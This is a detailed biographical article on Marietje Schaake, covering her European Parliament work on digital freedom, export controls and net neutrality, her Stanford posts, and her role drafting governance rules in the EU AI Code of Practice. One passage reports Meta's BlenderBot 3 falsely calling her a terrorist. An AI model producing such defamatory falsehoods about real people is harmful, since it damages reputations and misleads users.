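# Marietje Schaake: career from the European Parliament to Stanford

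## Who is Marietje Schaake, and how did she reach the European Parliament?

Marietje Schaake, born in Leiden on 28 October 1978, is a Dutch politician and writer on technology policy. From 2009 to 2019 she sat in the European Parliament, the European Union's directly elected chamber, as a member (MEP) for the social-liberal party Democrats 66 (D66). She is now a fellow at Stanford University. When she joined in 2019, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center announced posts for her at the center and at the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. She has advised the European Commission and the United Nations on AI, and has written *The Tech Coup* (2024) and *De Machtscode* (2026). According to DemocracyNext's *Marietje Schaake*, a profile by one of the non-profits she advises, she also writes a monthly column for the *Financial Times*.

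### School, Ohio and Amsterdam

Schaake went to secondary school at the Haags Montessori Lyceum in The Hague. She then studied liberal arts at Wittenberg University in Ohio, and later sociology, American studies and new media at the University of Amsterdam. In *An Interview with Dutch Politician Marietje Schaake*, published by the Yale student magazine The Politic, she said she spent one year in Ohio. Short biographies tend to list the two universities side by side, which makes it look as if she took a degree at each. She also told the magazine that she spent a year at art school during her Amsterdam studies and did a lot of volunteering.

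The interview is undated, but in it she mentions that Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, had set out options for the EU's future the week before, which he did in March 2017. She says she returned from Ohio twenty years earlier, so around 1997, when she was eighteen.

She holds an MA, though its year and subject are less clear. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's announcement of her appointment covers her parliamentary career but not her studies. The earliest sign of her interest in the subject she later became known for is her choice of new media, which she told The Politic had "everything to do with" the arrival of the World Wide Web and with globalization.

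### The tribunal and Capitol Hill

Schaake first thought of working for the United Nations, but was put off by an internship at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the UN court in The Hague that tried people for war crimes in the Balkan wars of the 1990s. She told The Politic that she believed in the court's purpose, but was disappointed by the heavy bureaucracy and too impatient for work that took so long to show results. She then spent time in the US House of Representatives, which she called "very inspiring".

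In an interview eight years into office, Schaake came closest to explaining why she went into politics. She said she wanted to do something for other people, money didn't interest her, and an international court was too slow. This is a politician's own account, and it doesn't explain why she chose D66 or a parliament that can take years to pass a law. She also said that politics takes stamina.

Schaake went to Washington on a Lantos Fellowship. Humanity in Action, a private human rights network, ran the fellowship, although biographies sometimes describe it as a fellowship of the House of Representatives. The network teaches students and young professionals about human rights and the history of the Holocaust. It developed the scheme with the Lantos family's foundation and placed its alumni in congressional offices. The Lantos Foundation's *Lantos Congressional Fellows Program* traces the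 idea to 2001, when Congressman Tom Lantos, a Holocaust survivor, led an effort to bring young Europeans interested in human rights to work in Congress.

*Humanity in Action* (2004), a report in Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, describes eight of the fellows at the start of a four-month stay. They helped with research, took telephone messages and sorted constituents' mail, much as other interns did. They had seminars on Mondays, and the programme included a visit to the Supreme Court and a taping of the CNN debate show *Crossfire*.

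According to the Roll Call report, all the fellows had to complete Humanity in Action's summer programme before they came to Washington. Humanity in Action's alumna profile, *Marietje Schaake*, puts her in the Amsterdam programme of 2003. If the same rule applied to her, she reached Capitol Hill in 2004 at the earliest. She may have been one of the eight fellows, but she is not among the five whom the newspaper quotes.

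### Adviser on integration and civil rights

Back in the Netherlands, Schaake worked for herself. *Marietje Schaake*, a speaker biography that the Berlin internet conference re:publica published around 2012, describes her as an independent adviser to governments, diplomats, businesses and NGOs on transatlantic relations, diversity and civil rights. Her clients included the US ambassador to the Netherlands, the Dutch foreign ministry and the president of the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights (a Washington umbrella body for American civil rights organisations). She also worked for cultural institutions, and one of her specialities was Muslims in Western countries. The biographies don't give dates or results for these jobs. Most of them must fall between her return from Washington and the 2009 campaign, so she had done this work for at most about five years when she stood for Parliament.

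Scoop's *Embassy Hosts Dutch-U.S. Muslim Dialogue* (2006) reproduces a leaked cable to Washington that gives some idea of the American side of that work. The cable describes a two-day conference that the US embassy in The Hague held in November 2006 with the Leadership Conference's education fund. A Dutch-born Islamist had murdered the filmmaker Theo van Gogh two years earlier, and integration was a sensitive subject. The organisers brought together 72 Dutch and American Muslims to discuss identity, the media and jobs, while another 48 officials, experts and business and civil rights leaders met in parallel sessions. They kept embassy staff and journalists out of the main discussions so that people would speak freely. Dutch contacts had been sceptical beforehand, and the embassy took care to assure them that it did not mean to lecture anyone.

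The ambassador and the president of the Leadership Conference both took part, so two of Schaake's known clients were working together on her subjects. The cable does not mention her, so any claim that she worked on the conference would be a guess.

Her biographies from this period also mention the Barney A. Karbank Memorial Award, a prize for leadership on human rights that she received in 2007. Humanity in Action gives this small award, worth $1,000, to its own fellows and lists six recipients in all.

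### A party with room for newcomers

D66 nominated Schaake for the European Parliament in the autumn of 2008. The party dates from 1966 and has nearly disappeared more than once. In 1974, after heavy losses in provincial elections, its members voted against dissolving it (D66, 2024). It joined the Liberal International, the worldwide federation of liberal parties, only in 1999. Some members objected because the federation included a few conservative parties, but D66's parliamentary leader, Thom de Graaf, replied that the party could help pull the federation to the left.

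In the European Parliament, members sit by political family and not by country. D66's MEPs belonged to the Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe (ALDE), the third-largest group in the chamber, and so did those of the VVD, the more conservative of the two Dutch liberal parties. (The group has since become Renew Europe.)

D66 was at a low point when it drew up its list for 2009, with three of the 150 seats in the Dutch lower house and a single MEP, Sophie in 't Veld, whom the party congress again chose as lead candidate. It ran under the slogan "Europa ja" (Europe, yes), presented itself as the only truly pro-European party and welcomed the idea of Turkey joining the EU. Schaake, an adviser on transatlantic relations and integration, suited that campaign well enough, and Turkey later became one of her subjects in Parliament. Staatscourant's *Kandidatenlijsten verkiezing van de leden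 van het Europees Parlement* (2009), the candidate lists in the Dutch government gazette, places her third of thirty, behind in 't Veld and Gerben-Jan Gerbrandij. She has not explained in the interviews cited here why the party ranked her so high.

### How third place became a seat

A Danish fellow on the Lantos programme, comparing American elections with those at home, told Roll Call, "In Europe, you vote more for the parties." This is especially true in the Netherlands, where candidates don't compete for constituencies. Voters choose one candidate from a party's list, and wherever they live, their vote counts first for the party. Parties then receive seats in proportion to their national vote totals.

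The official count, Staatscourant's *Proces-verbaal uitslag verkiezingen Europees Parlement* (2009), lists 4,553,864 valid votes for 25 seats in the election of 4 June 2009. The quota, the number of votes needed for a full seat, was therefore about 182,155. D66 received 515,422 votes (11.3 percent), or 2.83 quotas, which was enough for two full seats and left a large remainder.

D66 and the VVD had combined their lists, as Dutch law then allowed, so the electoral authorities counted them as one party in the first round of dividing the seats. Together they had enough votes for five full seats, and they gained a sixth when the authorities distributed the leftover seats. Each party received three. The pact made no difference for Schaake. Leftover seats go to whichever list would have the most votes per seat after receiving one more, and D66 on its own would have had 171,807 votes for each of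 three seats, comfortably enough to win a leftover seat.

D66 had three seats, and Schaake was third on its list, which alone would have elected her. But Dutch law also lets voters change a party's ranking. A candidate whose personal votes exceed 10 percent of the quota (about 18,215 votes in this case) goes ahead of those who fall short, as long as the party has seats to fill.

| Candidate | Place on list | Personal votes | Of these, in the Amsterdam district | Result |
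| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophie in 't Veld | 1 | 433,957 | 33,791 | Elected on personal votes |
| Gerben-Jan Gerbrandij | 2 | 18,107 | 1,015 | Elected on list order |
| Marietje Schaake | 3 | 18,662 | 4,013 | Elected on personal votes |
| Gerhard Mulder | 4 | 3,933 | 935 | Not elected |

Schaake cleared the threshold by fewer than 450 votes and Gerbrandij missed it by 109, so she overtook him. Her lead came from Amsterdam, where she lived and beat him by almost 3,000 votes. She trailed him in the rest of the country. If D66 had won only two seats, she would have been elected instead of him.

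Schaake's personal votes made up less than 4 percent of D66's total, while 84 percent of the party's voters chose in 't Veld, the well-known lead candidate. Votes for in 't Veld also helped elect the candidates ranked just below her, so Schaake, a newcomer, got in mainly because the party had placed her third months earlier. She took her seat in July 2009, aged 30.

### What an MEP can and cannot do

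An MEP cannot introduce a bill. With few exceptions, EU laws begin as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission can decline if it gives its reasons. Proposals go to Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states' governments. Both can amend a proposal, and both must approve the same text before it becomes law. D66's *Profiel Lijsttrekker Europees Parlement Verkiezingen 2024*, a job description for the party's lead candidate, accordingly calls Parliament a "co-legislator".

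In Parliament, a committee takes charge of each proposal and appoints one of its members as rapporteur. The rapporteur drafts Parliament's amendments and seeks a majority for them. Every other political group can name a "shadow" rapporteur to follow the file and negotiate on its behalf. After the committee votes, the rapporteur usually leads Parliament's side in closed talks with the Council and the Commission, and the full chamber votes on the outcome. An MEP can do most to shape a law as rapporteur, but still works on someone else's proposal and needs votes from other groups, since no group has a majority. In a 2024 interview with D66, Schaake advised new MEPs that they had to be willing to compromise if they wanted to achieve anything.

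An own-initiative report leads to a non-binding resolution. The process looks much like lawmaking from outside, since a committee picks a subject, a rapporteur drafts a text, and Parliament votes to adopt it. But there is no Commission proposal to work from, and the Council has no part in it. The resolution can put a subject on the agenda, and the Commission may take up its ideas later.

An MEP's power also depends on the policy area. In foreign policy, the governments decide, and Parliament can mostly just pass resolutions. Parliament gained more power over trade just after Schaake arrived, when the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009. The treaty made it co-legislator on trade rules and let it approve or reject trade agreements, but not amend them. Schaake worked on both foreign affairs and trade, so only some of her reports could change the law.

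Biographies of Schaake rarely distinguish between calling for an EU policy and making one. In 2012, re:publica introduced her as "rapporteur for the first EU strategy on digital freedom in foreign policy", but the document was an own-initiative report in which Parliament asked for such a strategy. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center went further in 2019 and credited her with "initiating the net neutrality law", the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. MEPs cannot formally initiate EU laws, and the Commission proposed this one. Schaake pressed for the rule and wrote amendments, which Parliament backed in April 2014.

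## What did she do in ten years as an MEP, and why did she leave?

Schaake sat on Parliament's committees for foreign affairs and international trade, and many of her files were about technology that affected both areas. She was rapporteur for several resolutions and for a binding law on trade in torture equipment. She was not Parliament's rapporteur for the net neutrality law, although Stanford credits her with it.

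### The Digital Freedom Strategy

In 2012 Schaake wrote an own-initiative report on digital freedom for the foreign affairs committee. She invited comments on a discussion paper and later called the result "crowd-sourced". Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's files, lists shadow rapporteurs from the conservative, socialist and Green groups. On 11 December Parliament adopted the report by 630 votes to 25, with 13 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary of the file, *Digital freedom strategy in EU foreign policy*.

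During the Arab Spring, which had begun less than two years earlier, protesters had organised online and by mobile phone, and governments had used the same networks to trace them, sometimes with equipment from European companies. In the debate recorded in the European Parliament's *Een strategie voor digitale vrijheid in het buitenlandbeleid van de EU* (2012), Schaake said that prisons were filling with dissidents whose phones and internet connections the authorities had broken into. The EU was paying for human rights work in some of these countries while European companies could sell their governments the means to spy on activists. Schaake therefore saw surveillance exports as a matter of foreign policy as well as commerce.

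Her case for internet access was similar. The European Commission already accepted that safe internet access was part of the Copenhagen criteria, the conditions a country must meet to join the EU. Parliament also argued that a state that censors the web on a large scale shuts out European online businesses, so the EU could treat censorship as a trade barrier.

The main demands in the European Parliament's 2012 resolution, *A digital freedom strategy in EU foreign policy*, concerned exports. Parliament urged the Commission to stop the "digital arms trade" and wanted a ban on selling repressive technology to authoritarian regimes. EU law already covered "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but Schaake argued that some jamming and interception products had no innocent use. Parliament called these "single-use" items and asked for a regularly updated list of countries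 to which nobody in the EU could sell them. It also said that any ban had to be decided case by case, which considerably softened the demand.

Parliament also wanted companies to assess the effect of new products on human rights from the research stage onwards, and wanted the EU to deny public contracts to firms that helped repressive governments. It wanted trade agreements and membership talks to include clauses guaranteeing unrestricted internet access. It also asked the EU to write net neutrality into its own law, because the EU would have little credibility abroad if it didn't protect digital freedom at home. But Schaake told the chamber that over-regulation would hurt the open internet, and the resolution includes a similar warning.

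The Slovak MEP Jaroslav Paška objected that technical embargoes would not stop a country like China from controlling its networks, and he preferred persuasion. He was probably right about China, which could build its own tools. But his objection doesn't address Schaake's other point, that European companies should not supply such tools.

Tonio Borg, replying for the Commission, welcomed the report and said officials were already discussing wider export controls. Schaake's own press release, *European Parliament endorses first ever Digital Freedom Strategy*, announced that Parliament had adopted a strategy, when it had only asked for one. Later biographies may have taken the claim from this release. *European Parliament calls for positive laws on net neutrality*, an analysis on the internet policy site Iptegrity, more accurately called the vote a strong message to the Commission.

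### From sanctions to export controls

When Parliament voted, the EU had already banned exports of monitoring technology to Syria and Iran. Schaake called these bans important but ad hoc. Such sanctions tend to come after a crackdown has begun, and they cover one country at a time. She wanted general rules, and Parliament asked the Commission for a new dual-use regulation under which the Commission would help coordinate and monitor national decisions.

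Parliament got some of what it wanted fairly soon. It had asked for "targeted repression technologies" to come under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty governments coordinate their export controls. In December 2013 those governments added certain hacking tools and network surveillance systems to their control list, and the EU followed in 2014. Schaake had argued for such controls, but she can't claim to have brought them about, because Britain and France proposed the additions.

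The Commission proposed a new dual-use regulation in September 2016. Klaus Buchner, a German Green, was Parliament's rapporteur, and Schaake pressed for stricter controls on surveillance technology. In January 2018 Parliament backed a position that made human rights central to licensing. The member states were divided and did not reach a deal with Parliament until November 2020, more than a year after Schaake had left.

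The regulation has applied since September 2021. It defines "cyber-surveillance items" as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. An exporter may need a licence even for a product not on the control list if national authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter who discovers such a risk must report it.

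This is much closer to what Schaake wanted than the law she found in 2009. But there is no list of banned countries, and national governments still decide on licences, so a government that wants to approve a sale has plenty of room to do so. (Her later writing on spyware returns to this.)

### The law on torture equipment

Schaake was more directly involved in revising the EU's rules on goods used for torture and execution. Since 2005 the EU had banned exports of equipment whose only practical use was torture or the death penalty, such as gallows and electric chairs, and had required licences for goods that could be misused for these purposes. Schaake was Parliament's rapporteur for the revision, which the Commission proposed in 2014. On 4 October 2016 Parliament approved the text it had negotiated with the Council.

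The revision dealt with ways around the export ban. Previously, a broker in the EU could arrange a sale of banned equipment between two countries outside it, and companies could advertise the equipment at European trade fairs. The new law prohibited both and restricted the transit of such equipment through the EU. It also gave the Commission a fast procedure for adding new products to the lists.

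### Net neutrality: who deserves the credit?

The EU's net neutrality rules began as part of a larger telecoms package, which the Commission proposed in September 2013. Neelie Kroes, a Dutch liberal like Schaake but from a different party, the VVD, was the commissioner in charge. Pilar del Castillo Vera, a Spanish conservative on the industry committee, was Parliament's rapporteur. Schaake was a shadow rapporteur on another committee's advisory opinion, and Parltrack's *Activities of Marietje SCHAAKE related to 2013/0309(COD)* lists 81 amendments under her name.

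The main dispute was over "specialised services", such as video on demand, which internet providers sell with guaranteed quality. Kroes argued that these services encouraged investment and that the EU should regulate them without stifling them. Her critics feared that providers would use the label to sell fast lanes to whoever could pay. In March 2014, the industry committee approved a text close to Kroes's. Schaake said the text left consumers exposed to powerful providers, as MLex's *Marietje Schaake statement on Telecom Single Market vote* (2014) reported the same day.

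In the full chamber, ALDE then tabled three amendments and the socialist, Green and left groups jointly tabled eight, according to the Council note *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2014). Schaake's amendments defined net neutrality as equal treatment of all internet traffic, "without discrimination, restriction or interference", whatever its sender, recipient or content. The other groups' definition differed by only a few words (Trautmann, Andersdotter and colleagues, *European single market for electronic communications*, 2014). Parliament passed both definitions on 3 April, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Voting List Net Neutrality Telecom Regulation 1st Plenary* (2014). It then adopted the whole package by 534 votes to 25, with 58 abstentions.

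Journalists and campaigners divided the credit for the amendments differently. EUobserver, a Brussels news site, named only Schaake as their author in *MEPs back net neutrality* (2014). Agence Europe's *Socialists and Greens satisfied with Del Castillo report* (2014) credited the Socialists and Greens, with support from the liberals and the left. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that had campaigned on the issue, praised four MEPs in *Net neutrality*: Schaake, Amelia Andersdotter, Catherine Trautmann and Petra Kammerevert. La Quadrature's account fits the list of amendments best. Schaake was one of several authors, and her particular contribution was probably to give the liberals, whose votes the majority depended on, a text of their own to vote for.

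In a press statement in March 2015, Schaake called the Council's weakened text on net neutrality unacceptable and its plan to postpone the end of mobile roaming charges "an insult to the European Parliament". More than 126 MEPs signed her protest letter within a day. Parliament's negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 30 June. They won an end to roaming surcharges from June 2017, but the Council refused to accept the definition of net neutrality. In the final debate, recorded in the European Parliament's *Europäischer Binnenmarkt der elektronischen Kommunikation* (2015), the German conservative Sabine Verheyen said that the Council shunned the term as the devil shuns holy water.

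The deal did keep a rule that providers must treat traffic equally, which people can enforce in national courts. But it had several loopholes that Schaake tried to close. Six days before the final vote, she tabled eleven amendments with the Austrian Green Michel Reimon and others (*European single market for electronic communications*, 2015).

| Subject | The deal with the Council | What Schaake and Reimon wanted |
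| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | No mention of "net neutrality" | Restore her 2014 definition, word for word |
| Zero-rating (exempting chosen services from a customer's data limit) | No ban; regulators may step in against some practices | Let each country make stricter rules |
| Types of traffic | Providers may treat them differently for technical reasons | Delete this permission |
| Congestion | Providers may act when congestion is "impending" | Allow action only on temporary or exceptional congestion |
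| Specialised services | Allowed where a service needs a specific level of quality | Allow only services that ordinary internet access cannot carry |

The change on types of traffic mattered because a provider can't look inside encrypted data to tell which category it belongs to. Schaake and Reimon feared that users would have to choose "the slow lane or the unsafe lane". Big video companies would escape the problem because a provider can guess what Netflix is sending from the data's source, but it can't do this for a small site.

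Parliament rejected every amendment on 27 October 2015. *Europese interne markt voor elektronische communicatie* (2015), the European Parliament's record of MEPs' explanations of their votes, shows that Schaake's own group was split. The Danish liberal Jens Rohde voted against the amendments because he thought a single change would make the deal fail, leaving the EU with no date for ending roaming charges and no rules on net neutrality. Marian Harkin, an Irish member of the group, voted for them. Rohde had a reasonable point, since only the Netherlands and Slovenia had strong national laws. It is unclear whether the Council would have let the popular roaming deal fail over a definition.

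La Quadrature du Net's *Net Neutrality* (2015) gave the result as 500 votes to 163. But the French MEP Nicolas Bay noted that members voted on changes to the Council's text and held no final vote on the text itself, so the figure may refer to a motion to reject the Council's position.

Schaake called the outcome a "missed opportunity" and blamed too much attention to national telecom companies, according to Business Insider's *The European Parliament just dealt a major blow to net neutrality* (2015). She complained in particular that the text was vague. The government of her own country, the Netherlands, agreed with part of this criticism. In a statement published by the Council of the EU (2015), it explained that it had voted against the regulation because the text did not clearly ban price discrimination, and that it would now have to withdraw its own ban.

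The law's vague wording later turned out better for her side than she expected. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that zero-rating offers by Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary broke the rule on equal treatment. But Schaake played a smaller part in the law than Stanford suggests. She helped write Parliament's opening position, failed to keep the definition in the negotiations, and then led an unsuccessful attempt to restore it.

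### Culture, the press and trade

Schaake's first report was on culture in the EU's foreign relations. Parliament adopted the resolution on 12 May 2011, though some biographies date the report to March. She returned to the subject in the Digital Freedom Strategy, where Parliament described culture as a way to keep contact open when political relations are blocked. Her report on press and media freedom around the world followed in June 2013, and she again put a draft online for comments. Both were own-initiative reports.

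She also founded the intergroup on the digital agenda, where MEPs from different parties and countries could discuss technology policy. Intergroups are informal and do not handle legislation, but they help MEPs find allies in other parties.

She became ALDE's coordinator on the trade committee, organising the group's position and helping to decide who handled which file. She had already opposed ACTA, an international anti-counterfeiting agreement that critics saw as a threat to internet freedom and that Parliament rejected in 2012. But she did not oppose trade agreements in general. She spoke for the liberals on the EU's agreement with Canada, which Parliament approved in 2017, and on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a much larger proposed agreement with the United States. The TTIP talks stalled in 2016, so Parliament never voted on a treaty.

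### Kenya and the cyberspace commission

In 2017 the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, appointed Schaake to lead its observers at Kenya's general election on 8 August. Two days after the vote, Schaake said the mission had seen no signs of manipulation in the voting and would analyse the counting of results later. On 1 September Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the presidential election, mainly because the electoral commission had failed to transmit and check the results properly.

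The opposition leader, Raila Odinga, accused international observers of covering up fraud. The charge was too broad in the EU's case, because Schaake's statement was preliminary and distinguished the voting from the count, where the court found the worst problems. But people were waiting to hear whether the election was sound, and a reassuring early statement from foreign observers was bound to influence them, despite its reservations.

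The same year, she joined the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group of experts that worked until 2019. She helped draft its eight norms for responsible behaviour online, which were not binding on governments. Among other things, the commission wanted states to leave alone the internet's basic infrastructure and the technical systems that elections depend on.

### The contest she lost

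D66 placed Schaake third on its list again in 2014. She received 41,236 personal votes, more than twice as many as in 2009, and the party won four seats.

In 2018 Schaake ran to lead D66's list in the next European election. Party members chose the lead candidate, and she reached the final round against Sophie in 't Veld, who had led the list in both of Schaake's earlier campaigns. In 't Veld won by 55 percent to 45. In September Schaake announced that she would not seek a third term.

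Schaake could still have stood lower on the list. But she had been willing to stay on as leader and decided to leave only after the members chose someone else, so the result must have strongly influenced her decision. A lower place would also have been less secure than before, as D66 won only two seats in May 2019. Her term ended that July.

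## What has she done at Stanford and as an adviser on AI?

Schaake started at Stanford in the autumn of 2019 as the first international policy director of the Cyber Policy Center and the first international policy fellow of the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Since then she has held many advisory posts, most of them part-time. Of these, her work on the EU's Code of Practice was the most directly relevant to AI companies.

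### The Stanford posts

The directorship was the broader job. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center announced that she would do research leading to recommendations for governments and industry, teach courses on cyber policy, bring leaders from around the world to campus, and represent the center to governments, NGOs and technology companies. At HAI, she was to work with faculty to turn research into usable policy proposals and help the institute work with AI leaders elsewhere. In 2020, for instance, she led a group of students and others who sent the European Commission comments on its plans for AI.

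She is now a non-resident fellow at the center, according to its profile of her, and no longer its policy director. HAI's profile still lists her as an international policy fellow. The Copenhagen Democracy Summit was already using the non-resident title in her speaker biography in 2025. Lawfare, DemocracyNext and the news research center CNTI still list her as policy director. CNTI also lists her as an adviser to a European commissioner who left office in 2024, so its page is probably out of date. Stanford's own profile is out of date too, since it still lists her as a member of a UN body that finished its work that year.

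### A chatbot calls her a terrorist

In August 2022 Schaake's Stanford colleague Jen King asked BlenderBot 3, Meta's publicly available research chatbot, "Who is a terrorist?" The chatbot replied that it depended on whom you asked, but that some governments and two international organisations considered Maria Renske Schaake a terrorist. It then described her political career correctly.

The New York Times' *What Can You Do When A.I. Lies About You?* (2023) reported Meta's explanation that the model had combined two unrelated pieces of information in one sentence. Schaake couldn't work out why the model had used her full name, which she rarely uses herself.

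She told the Daily Dot, in *‘AI cannot be an excuse’*, that a person with a public profile could easily disprove such a claim, but that someone living under a repressive government might not so easily survive a false statement about a crime, their political opinions or their sexual orientation. "Society is not a pool of people to experiment on," she said, calling for independent oversight of companies and minimum quality standards before they release a product.

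Meta defended public demonstrations as a way to build better systems. It also sent the Daily Dot a screenshot of a similar conversation in which the chatbot denied that Schaake was a terrorist and called her a member of parliament in the Netherlands. That was also wrong, because she had served in the European Parliament and left three years earlier.

She did not sue. In 2022 she said it would be interesting to see how the law protects people against statements by algorithms, but a year later she told the New York Times that she generally disliked lawsuits and would have had no idea where to start. Later updates seemed to fix the error, and Meta closed the project in June 2023.

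### Advisory posts from 2019 onwards

Most of the bodies she joined could only advise, campaign or help people. The first was the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva NGO that helps victims of cyberattacks, investigates attacks and promotes responsible behaviour online. She was its part-time president from its founding in November 2019 and chaired its advisory board. Stéphane Duguin, formerly of the EU police agency Europol, ran it as chief executive. Digital Watch's *CyberPeace Institute founded in Geneva* names Mastercard, Microsoft and the Hewlett Foundation as the first funders. The Stanford Social Innovation Review later added Facebook and the Ford Foundation to the list. According to the CyberPeace Institute, Schaake stepped down as president on 1 January 2022 to spend more time on a book, but stayed on the advisory board.

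Schaake criticised Facebook despite the money it had provided. In September 2020 she joined the "Real Facebook Oversight Board", which Wikipedia describes as a monitoring group of 25 members. The group chose its name to mock Facebook's official Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions on individual posts. Her group could only put public pressure on Facebook. Her biographies do not give an end date for her membership.

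In March 2021 she became a senior adviser to Eurasia Group, a New York firm that advises clients on political risk. Eurasia Group (2021) said she would concentrate on public-sector and non-profit clients and present a weekly video series, "Cyber in 60 Seconds", for its media arm. She later hosted a series on AI there too. In September 2021 the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2021), a private organisation that mediates in armed conflicts, put her on its board to help with its work on online hate speech and misinformation. In December 2022 she also became a senior fellow at the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank now called CFG, to work on the governance of emerging technology, and she still held that post in 2025.

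She returned to the EU institutions in April 2023, when Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital and competition policy, took her on as a special adviser on the geopolitics of technology, as Table.Media's *Technology geopolitics* (2023) reported. Special advisers assist a commissioner directly but have no vote in the Commission. She probably held the post only briefly, since the European Commission's *Role of special advisers* lists Lars Frølund, who worked on research and innovation, as Vestager's only special adviser around mid-2024.

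In October 2023, Schaake was appointed to the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres convened for twelve months to recommend how countries should govern the technology together. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* counts 39 members from 33 countries, selected from more than 2,000 nominations. They served in a personal capacity. Schaake had earlier been a candidate to become the UN's first technology envoy but did not get the job.

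The group issued an interim report in December 2023 and its final report on 19 September 2024. Its proposals included an international scientific panel on AI, a regular policy dialogue between governments and a fund to help poorer countries. Global Partners Digital, a campaign group that had supported the members' work, welcomed the project in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) as a possible opening for the UN to coordinate a fragmented field. The UN General Assembly agreed to create the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. Schaake's contribution to the report is impossible to measure. The final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), describes its text as a "majority consensus" and adds that no member need endorse every point.

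She also sits on the boards or advisory boards of several non-profits, including the digital rights group Access Now, the European Council on Foreign Relations and MERICS, a German institute that studies China. She is a member of French President Emmanuel Macron's "Tech Thinkers" council.

Most of what she earned from these roles is not public. The Eurasia Group post is the most likely to have been paid, because the group is a commercial firm, but its announcement does not mention pay. The Commission pays only some of its special advisers. They work about 25 days a year, and the daily fee is 1/22 of an official's monthly basic salary, so a paid adviser would earn little more than one month's salary in a year. The CyberPeace Institute said only that the presidency was part-time.

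### Drafting the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that these models in particular could cause. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the practical detail to a code of practice. Companies don't have to sign the code, but following it is a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

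The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, picked independent experts in the autumn of 2024 to lead the drafting. It split the work among four groups:

- Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright.
- Working Group 2 covered the assessment of systemic risk.
- Working Group 3, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covered technical measures to reduce it.
- Working Group 4, under Schaake, covered governance measures, such as who in a company is responsible for a risk and whom the company must tell when something goes wrong.

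Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung were Schaake's vice-chairs. The chairs' opening statement in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says the AI Office chose them partly for their independence, "including absence of financial interests".

A public consultation brought in 427 submissions before the chairs began. They published a first draft in November 2024, which received 354 written responses, and a second on 19 December, which received 336. The third followed on 11 March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) put the number of participants at around 1,000, including companies, researchers, campaigners and observers from governments. A closing message to participants, which the picture-industry association CEPIC has republished, gave a figure of more than 1,400. The chairs also held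 separate workshops for AI companies.

The AI Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. The final version came out on 10 July, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties it covers took effect. Its safety part had ten commitments, down from sixteen in the third draft, although the number alone doesn't show whether the text became weaker.

Schaake signed the first draft as chair of Working Group 4 and is listed in the same role on the cover of the final safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). All three safety groups signed the whole chapter. The parts on internal responsibility and incident reporting fit her group's subject best, but she shared the drafting with eight other chairs and vice-chairs and had to take account of hundreds of comments.

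### What the Code asks of companies

The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must divide responsibility for that risk across the company, from the board down. The Code suggests an arrangement that will normally satisfy this commitment:

- A board committee oversees how the company handles risk.
- Senior executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates.
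- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and cannot also run research or products.
- An internal audit function checks the system and reports to the board, with outside help where appropriate.

Banks similarly separate the people who take risks from those who check them. This separation gives at least one senior person a reason to object when a product team wants to release a model quickly. The board must also make sure that the people who check risks have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

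The Code is less strict about how companies treat employees who raise concerns. It requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of signs of one, such as anonymous staff surveys, yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. Companies don't have to adopt every example.

The rules for incident reporting are much firmer. A company must send a first report to the AI Office within a fixed time after it learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly, in serious harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

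| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The first report covers basic facts, such as who was harmed, what led to the harm and how the company has responded. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report analysing the causes within 60 days. It must also look for incidents itself, for example in news reports and on social media. Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, presumably so that companies are less reluctant to come forward.

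### What the chairs asked of the Commission

On the day of publication, Schaake and the other safety chairs and vice-chairs issued a joint statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", but warned that the Commission was not yet ready to enforce it.

They worried first about staffing, and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole AI Act team to 200. They thought the Commission hired too slowly and paid too little to compete for technical experts, and pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by offering higher pay and trips to California. They also noticed that the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow new developments in AI, and asked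 for a unit to do that.

They said existing legal protection for whistleblowers had gaps. They asked the AI Office to set up its own channel where people could report problems anonymously, with the same rights as when reporting to national authorities. A voluntary code could not create that channel, which may partly explain why the code's text on whistleblowers is so cautious.

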